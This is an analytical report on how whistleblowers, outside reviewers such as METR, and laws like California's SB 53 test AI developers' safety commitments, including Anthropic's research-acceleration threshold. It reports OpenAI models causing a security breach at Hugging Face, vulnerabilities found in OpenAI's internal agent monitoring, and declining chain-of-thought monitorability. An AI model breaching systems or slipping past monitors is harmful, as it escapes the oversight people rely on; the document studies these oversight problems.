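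OpenAI later produced some evidence for the employees' view that the missing monitoring mattered. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the incident in October with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Staff might have had more than a day to step in. The test probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI knew by then what kind of behaviour to look for.

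The employees could have been right about the danger even if OpenAI had not breached its own framework. OpenAI could have neglected the monitoring and still followed the framework if it did not yet consider its models Critical or expect them to become so.

OpenAI did not tell Congress about the emails before the Times published its article. Representative Greg Casar of Texas had written to the company after the breach, but its reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings, according to a later letter by Casar and other House Democrats. The article appeared four weeks after that reply.

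Other staff had complained for years that OpenAI's secrets were too easy to reach. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who described concerns dating from before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work.

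OpenAI answered this complaint more specifically, saying that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared store did not contain its model weights. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The change matched what staff had asked for, but the breach is a more likely cause than their complaints, which were several years old.

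In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel and meetings. If the charge is true, it supports the general worry about insiders, though the shared code store may not have been involved.

Independent security researchers also told the Times that they had found flaws that let them read employees' internal communications and could have exposed OpenAI's code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, but the company said it acted promptly. The researchers' findings carry particular weight because they did not depend on unhappy employees' accounts.

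### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and explained his decision in a statement on X. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (Jamaica Observer, 2026). He also warned that the leading developers did not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody had given them.

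These are serious claims from someone who had seen two leading developers from the inside, and the summer's incidents made them easier to believe. But they concern the whole industry and the state of the science. A developer could follow every procedure in its framework and still not know how to control its models. The colleague's agreement is good evidence that people at Anthropic fear what they are building, which the company's leaders also say in public, but it does little to show whether Anthropic kept a particular promise.

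The breach at Hugging Face contributed to Coxon's resignation, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The breach was an accident caused by OpenAI's models, so the resignation was not solely a judgment on Anthropic's own conduct.

Coxon drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. The same month, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies were already under pressure over their models' behaviour, so it is hard to say how much Coxon's resignation added to it.

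### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. On 8 October they made public a letter to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied having knowingly broken the company's rules. Together with their posts on X, the letter sets out what each of them understood the accusation to be:

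| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher understood it | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job. |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets. | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared material. |
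| Wang | Access to an executive's email. | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |

They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work.

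OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say publicly what they had shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

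Reports emerged later in October that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI had let Redwood and METR examine its records of the Hugging Face breach for six days, so contact with people there was not improper in itself. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, but the setting may have erased the best evidence of whether the researchers passed on anything confidential.

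OpenAI had good reason to control its secrets, as the charge against its engineer that month showed. A company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share with an outside group. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He took no position on whether the dismissals were fair.

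But employees need to know what they are allowed to do. The three researchers wrote that policies for the breach investigation were "being developed in real time" and that they had followed the norms at the time. OpenAI called the same policies "clear". Dated copies of each version would largely settle this disagreement. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule would also help the employees who had complained that too many people could see the company's secrets.

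### The pledge they feared OpenAI would drop

In their letter, the researchers cited Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it still meant to keep the promise. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

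Outsiders could check this fear against later events. OpenAI's November announcement of assessments from within the company, by METR and others, showed that it had not dropped the pledge. The researchers may still have been right to worry. OpenAI may have intended to keep its promise all along, or their public warning may have made it too embarrassing to break.

They also wanted OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, especially by reading its chain of thought. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as having fought for this and for outside access. OpenAI's own tests support their concern, having found Astra's reasoning less revealing than its predecessor's. The researchers also quoted an OpenAI leader, whom they called Jakub, as saying that monitorability was "unfortunately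 trending in a negative direction". Outsiders can therefore accept the concern without deciding who was right about the dismissals.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. California's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two investigations concern security incidents and safety practices, so they may never establish why OpenAI dismissed the three.

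### Why people leave, and why they stay quiet

People who resign over safety may believe that their employer broke a promise, that nobody should build the technology, or that they can do more good as campaigners. They may have more than one of these motives, and they seldom separate them in a resignation letter.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly issued warnings as they left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. About two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Sharma did not mention that promise, and a personal change of direction explains his letter at least as well as a link to the withdrawal does.

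A departing employee's next job can also raise doubts about their criticism. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving, which gave him a possible interest in criticising his old employer. But his claim about his team's compute became more credible when people with no public stake in the argument later told Fortune the same thing.

Confidentiality makes vague statements hard to interpret. An employee who knows that a team skipped a test may be unable to name the model, the test or the date without breaking a contract, and so may sound in public just like someone who only feels uneasy. When OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms, former staff could criticise the company but still had to keep its secrets.

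Employees' silence is at least as hard to interpret. Before May 2024, former OpenAI employees who said nothing might have been satisfied, or they might have been protecting their shares. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that called for a way to slow development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, which suggests that many staff there were willing to disagree in public that summer. Wang wrote after her dismissal that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". If her former colleagues believe this, fewer of them will speak up, even if nothing else at the company has changed.

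### How much should a warning count?

A warning is informative if employees are much more likely to give it when the company has broken a commitment than when it hasn't. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. If B means that the company broke a particular commitment and W is what outsiders observe, then:

P(B | W) = P(W | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(W | B) × P(B) + P(W | not B) × P(not B)]

Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% suspicion that a developer has broken a commitment. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works:

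| What outsiders observe | Chance of this if the company broke the commitment | Chance of this if it kept the commitment | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resignation with a general warning | 12% | 10% | 23% |
| One specific warning | 15% | 3% | 56% |
| Specific warnings from two independent people | 2.25% | 0.09% | 86% |
| No specific warning | 85% | 97% | 18% |
| No specific warning, at a company where fear has silenced two-thirds of those who would have given one | 95% | 99% | 19% |

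The resignation barely changes the outsider's view because people leave with general warnings almost as often when the company has kept its commitments as when it has broken them. A specific warning matters more because fewer people would give one without cause. If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the outsider's suspicion stays at 56%.

Employees' silence is only weak evidence that safety isn't being neglected, because most employees say nothing whether it is or not. If they are afraid to speak up, their silence is almost no evidence at all. Companies therefore gain less than they might think from pointing out that nobody has complained. Real cases don't come with numbers like these, and two employees who seem to be independent sources may have heard the same rumour.

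### Commitments, documents and witnesses

The most useful thing an employee can do is name the commitment they believe the company broke. For example, "The policy required this test before release, and the team ran it two weeks afterwards" identifies a rule, a release and a record that someone could ask to see. A general claim such as "The company has stopped caring about safety" could stand for years without anyone being able to show whether it is true. An employee can often give the rule and the kind of evidence without revealing any secret.

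The two OpenAI employees wrote their emails before the breach, so hindsight can't explain their concerns. The three dismissed researchers already had a reason to defend themselves when they wrote their letter. The letter is still useful evidence, but messages from September in which a manager approved the researchers' contacts with METR would be stronger.

An employee who takes a copy of such a document home may break the same policy that OpenAI cited against the three. A dissent channel could reduce this risk by sending each person a receipt with the date and a cryptographic hash of their message. An investigator could later check the company's copy against the receipt, so the employee would not have to keep any confidential text.

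The New York Times article, its Chinese summary and the House letter count as one source for the emails, because all three rely on the Times. AsiaOne's five sources could include one or both of the employees who spoke to the Times. The security researchers who found flaws from outside are more clearly independent. The three dismissed researchers know different facts about different incidents, but they wrote their letter together and share an interest in how people see their dismissals.

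The company's answer can also help if it includes details a reviewer can check. OpenAI said that its shared code store did not contain model weights, which a reviewer with access could check in an afternoon. Its statement that it took every report seriously gave the reviewer nothing to look up. For the emails about monitoring, a useful answer would include what the executives decided, which monitors were running during the tests, and whether anyone reconsidered the decision before July.

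## What do outside reviewers add, and what limits them?

An outside reviewer can read records that employees may not take home, and risks less than an employee would by reporting what they show. But the developer usually decides whom to invite, what they can see, and how much of the review to publish.

### How a compliance review works

In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The developer might hire an accounting firm, a law firm or a technical organisation such as METR. Accountants know how to trace a decision through a company's records, but they may not recognise a badly run hacking test. AI testers would, but they may have little experience of auditing a company, so a joint team could cover both skills.

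The reviewer begins by turning the framework into questions that can be answered. Anthropic's policy, for example, says that a risk report must describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anyone can check that Anthropic met this rule with its second report. The report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier, as The Next Web noted. The policy's 30-day deadline for reporting on riskier internal models is harder to check, because a reviewer would have to know when staff started using each model, what the tests showed and when executives reached their conclusion.

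The reviewer then gathers evidence from documents, interviews and samples of the developer's records. Suppose a developer has promised to monitor every internal use of a new model, but 5% of uses go unmonitored. A reviewer who examines 20 uses at random has a 36% chance of missing the problem (0.95²⁰). With 60 uses, the chance falls to about 5%. These odds hold only if the reviewer picks the sample, because a developer that chose the examples could leave out the unmonitored uses.

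Before finishing, the reviewer normally shows the developer a draft so that the developer can correct factual errors. In the final report, the reviewer could rate each commitment as kept, partly kept, broken or "could not be determined". A reviewer of OpenAI's work on Astra in August 2026 might well have needed the last rating, because the company's framework did not make clear when the duty to halt began.

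A developer that wants a review has to make several choices, and each one affects how much the result is worth:

| Choice | Light review | Demanding review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | One firm that the developer picks | A team with both auditing and technical experience |
| What do they see? | Documents that the developer supplies | Documents, interviews and records that the reviewers select |
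| What do they report? | One overall verdict | A finding and reasons for each commitment |
| Who reads it? | Executives and directors | Directors and regulators in full, and the public with redactions |
| What happens next? | The developer considers the advice | The developer must answer each finding, and fix serious ones before its next release |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Once a year, and after serious incidents |

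Staff who expect someone to check their work have more reason to follow the rules. Directors learn about problems that executives might not mention, and customers or governments get some assurance that doesn't come from the company.

Reviews also take money and staff time. A developer that volunteers for one may suffer more bad publicity than a careless rival that doesn't. Giving outsiders access to secrets also creates more places where someone could steal them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by making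 reviewers read the most sensitive files on company premises.

### A developer's own policy and an outside standard

A developer can pass a compliance review because its policy requires very little. If its framework commits it to testing "regularly", it may comply by testing once every two years. A reviewer who applied an outside standard would ask whether that was often enough.

Compliance reviewers can catch broken promises and some convenient reinterpretations, but they don't catch a developer weakening a commitment by rewriting it. If a developer doubles the interval between tests and then keeps to the new schedule, a compliance reviewer finds no breach. Someone has to compare the old and new texts to catch the change.

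Good outside standards would solve this problem, but Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that none exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She pointed out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders would do more good for now by investigating open questions and publishing what they find.

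Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more optimistic about audits. They want auditors to verify a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses internally and never releases. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in the demand for such work.

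Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to best practice as of January 2026. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. Only at Level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. The paper says that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

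Even an audit that reached the near-term goal could miss deception by a determined developer. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything.

Audits can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when one of them changes. For instance, an auditor who found that Anthropic's biological filters worked could have named the platforms tested. Readers would then have known that the finding did not cover the platforms where contractors were using models without filters.

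### What Anthropic's policy promises

The yearly compliance review in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only procedures. Outside review of the risk reports is separate, and in its introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic says only that it aims to have credible, independent parties review the reports.

The wording is firmer for models that cross the threshold for AI-accelerated research. For these models, Anthropic plans to publish risk reports reviewed by "at least one expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it estimates the acceleration slightly too low, it is not yet committed to the outside review that might correct the estimate.

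The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when thezvi wrote about it.

Anthropic has invited METR to review several reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. These reviews prepared METR for the harder question of whether AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research enough to meet the threshold in the company's policy.

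### METR's objections to the February report

Anthropic set this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR published its review in May.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions badly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

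A larger gap in Anthropic's reasoning was its focus on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research long before that.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in the report. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in any important field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

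METR's review showed that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion with a poor argument. A compliance review might have missed this, since Anthropic had published a report on the required subject. The flaw matters because the same argument might have seemed just as reassuring about a later model that really was dangerous.

METR's review was also limited. The report relied substantially on private evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

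### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was publicly reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explained that this was relative to the pace Anthropic would have expected without help from AI.

METR also received the private version of the report, which was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

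The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is below 2 and Anthropic suspected the true figure was even lower. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was fairly sure, when it had privately written that the opposite was plausible. The public version left out doubt about the number on which the threshold depends, and only someone who read both versions could have noticed.

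On 5 November, METR published its review of this part of the August report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came almost four months after the date the report described, too late to affect how Anthropic used those models over the summer.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

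The review was part of a much larger investigation. METR published the results on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

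Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. This date matters because an unreleased model can help build its successor while the public is still using the previous model.

METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR and Redwood Research took a more hands-on approach at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a three-week exercise, they found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected working systems, but METR has not verified this.

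METR measured progress at Anthropic using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The unreleased models made a real difference to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared the result with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 from one of Anthropic's system cards. He noted that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, which an outsider could not have learned from published documents.

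METR also considered evidence besides the test scores. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but said this guess was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on an answer.

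Staff were more confident about their personal productivity. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for the computing power to run it.

Press coverage left out much of the uncertainty in the results. AP (2026) summarized them by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

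### Had progress doubled?

Anthropic's policy requires progress to double, and METR's best estimate was 1.9. It would be easy to conclude that the models had not crossed the threshold, but the interval includes values on both sides of 2. The answer depends on how sure the company has to be before it acts:

| Possible rule | Figure to compare with 2 | Has it crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | 1.9 | No |
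| Act only when confident that progress has at least doubled | 1.5, the lower limit | No |
| Act when doubling cannot be ruled out | 2.8, the upper limit | Yes |

Under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that certain conditions hold. But the definition does not specify which rule to use, so honest people could read the same number and disagree about what the company had to do.

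It is unclear from the figure of 1.9 whether progress had at least doubled, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the interval describes how likely each value is, with half the probability on either side of 1.9 and the rest of the curve fitted to the limits on a logarithmic scale. The chance that progress had at least doubled is then about 40%. A symmetrical curve centred midway between the two limits on the same scale would be just as reasonable, and would put the chance at about 56%.

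More data might help, but METR would probably need more than 50 times as many independent measurements. The best estimate is 1.9, so the upper part of the interval would have to be about seven and a half times narrower to exclude 2, and this kind of uncertainty often shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable methods of analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores showed, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

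METR's baseline also differed from the policy's. One of the policy's baselines is Anthropic's fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. METR used the overall rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than that overall rate, progress would now be about 1.6 times the policy's baseline (1.9 ÷ 1.2).

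The condition about the cause is easier to meet, because Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess of 80% would easily meet that standard.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report and the policy together that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Earlier that week, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

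On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that the company had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy's wording allows this. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

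Anthropic was cautious to base the decision on expectations rather than wait for a measurement that might never have been precise enough. This also made the decision harder to check. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish the details.

### What Anthropic removed

A redaction right is a developer's agreed power to remove non-public information from an outside reviewer's published report. Anthropic had this right over METR's assessment. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had used it and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

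METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

METR's terms with AI companies have varied between projects. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which private evidence it could make public. The terms were tighter when three METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes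 (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's project | What it could see | What the companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models and private evidence | Approve which private evidence became public, without editorial control | METR said that, except where noted, nothing further that it had to leave out was important to its conclusions |
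| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact private information, but not stop METR from disclosing this | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

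Anthropic removed a great deal from the November assessment but nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen many more secrets by November. If so, deeper access makes a reviewer's conclusion better informed but harder for readers to check.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

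This reason is serious because, if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing the methods that speed it up could make the danger worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. A measurement of how much faster research has become might reveal very little about how to achieve the same speedup.

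METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. An evaluator may lose all access if it objects too often, but readers have little reason to trust it if it never objects.

In September, Cotra argued for publishing the evidence behind reviews. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, she said, outsiders can't tell a careful reviewer from an overly friendly one, companies can get away with choosing the friendly one, and other developers can't learn from the findings. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. METR's disclosures in the November assessment at least let readers see where the public evidence ended.

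A second outside reader could reduce the problem by reading the full report and saying whether each redaction matched the company's stated reason, without revealing what was redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information.

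Besides redacting a report, a developer can limit a review by dropping part of it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check after it had started but before METR had reached any conclusion, and the public knows this only because METR said so. An outsider would need similar figures on computing power to judge a promise like OpenAI's 20% pledge.

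### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays?

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment. It is funded mainly by donations, and says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it bars donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use significant amounts of free access to the companies' models. Anthropic also provided this access for the November work, where METR used it mostly to analyse data. Losing free model access would be inconvenient, but this kind of work would be impossible without access to the companies' records.

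Reviewers can also have personal reasons to go easy on a developer. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. That would be hard on a small field where the same few organisations compete for people who understand the most advanced models.

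Under the conditions for independence that Anthropic set in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a commercial interest in the relationship, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with the company.

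Good evidence from another field shows that these arrangements matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

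The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether payment, random assignment or repeated measurements mattered most. AI developers could copy part of the design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the reviewer. But very few organisations can judge whether AI has doubled the speed of AI research, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. Repeating the measurement would also be difficult, because a second team would need the same access to Anthropic's private data that METR had.

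## Does it help when the law makes a developer follow its own policy?

An outside reviewer needs a developer's permission to see its records, but a state attorney general can demand them. California's attorney general has had a new reason to do so since January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, though the developer still writes it.

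The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement in 1982, called "enforced self-regulation". He reasoned that a company knows its own operations better than a regulator does and can write rules that fit them. In his version, unlike California's, a government agency had to approve the rules before they took effect, so it could reject any that were too weak.

### What SB 53 requires

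The full duties under California's SB 53 apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risks, according to the statute as reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Catastrophic risks are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

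The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models the developer uses internally, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could change a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the release with the old rule.

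With each new model, the developer must also summarise the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. This summary can go in a system card. Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

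SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can ask for it.

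Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Before passing the law, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 (California State Assembly, 2025).

### The European and New York versions

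The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, and one that does not sign the Code must show that it complies by other means. Signatories promise to write a framework, follow it, and give each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

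The Code leaves developers less freedom than SB 53 does, because it names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. But much of the evidence goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments agreed at the time modelled its requirements for developers' safety frameworks on California's and set a start date of 1 January 2027.

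| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework? | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions |
| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes, if it signs | Yes |
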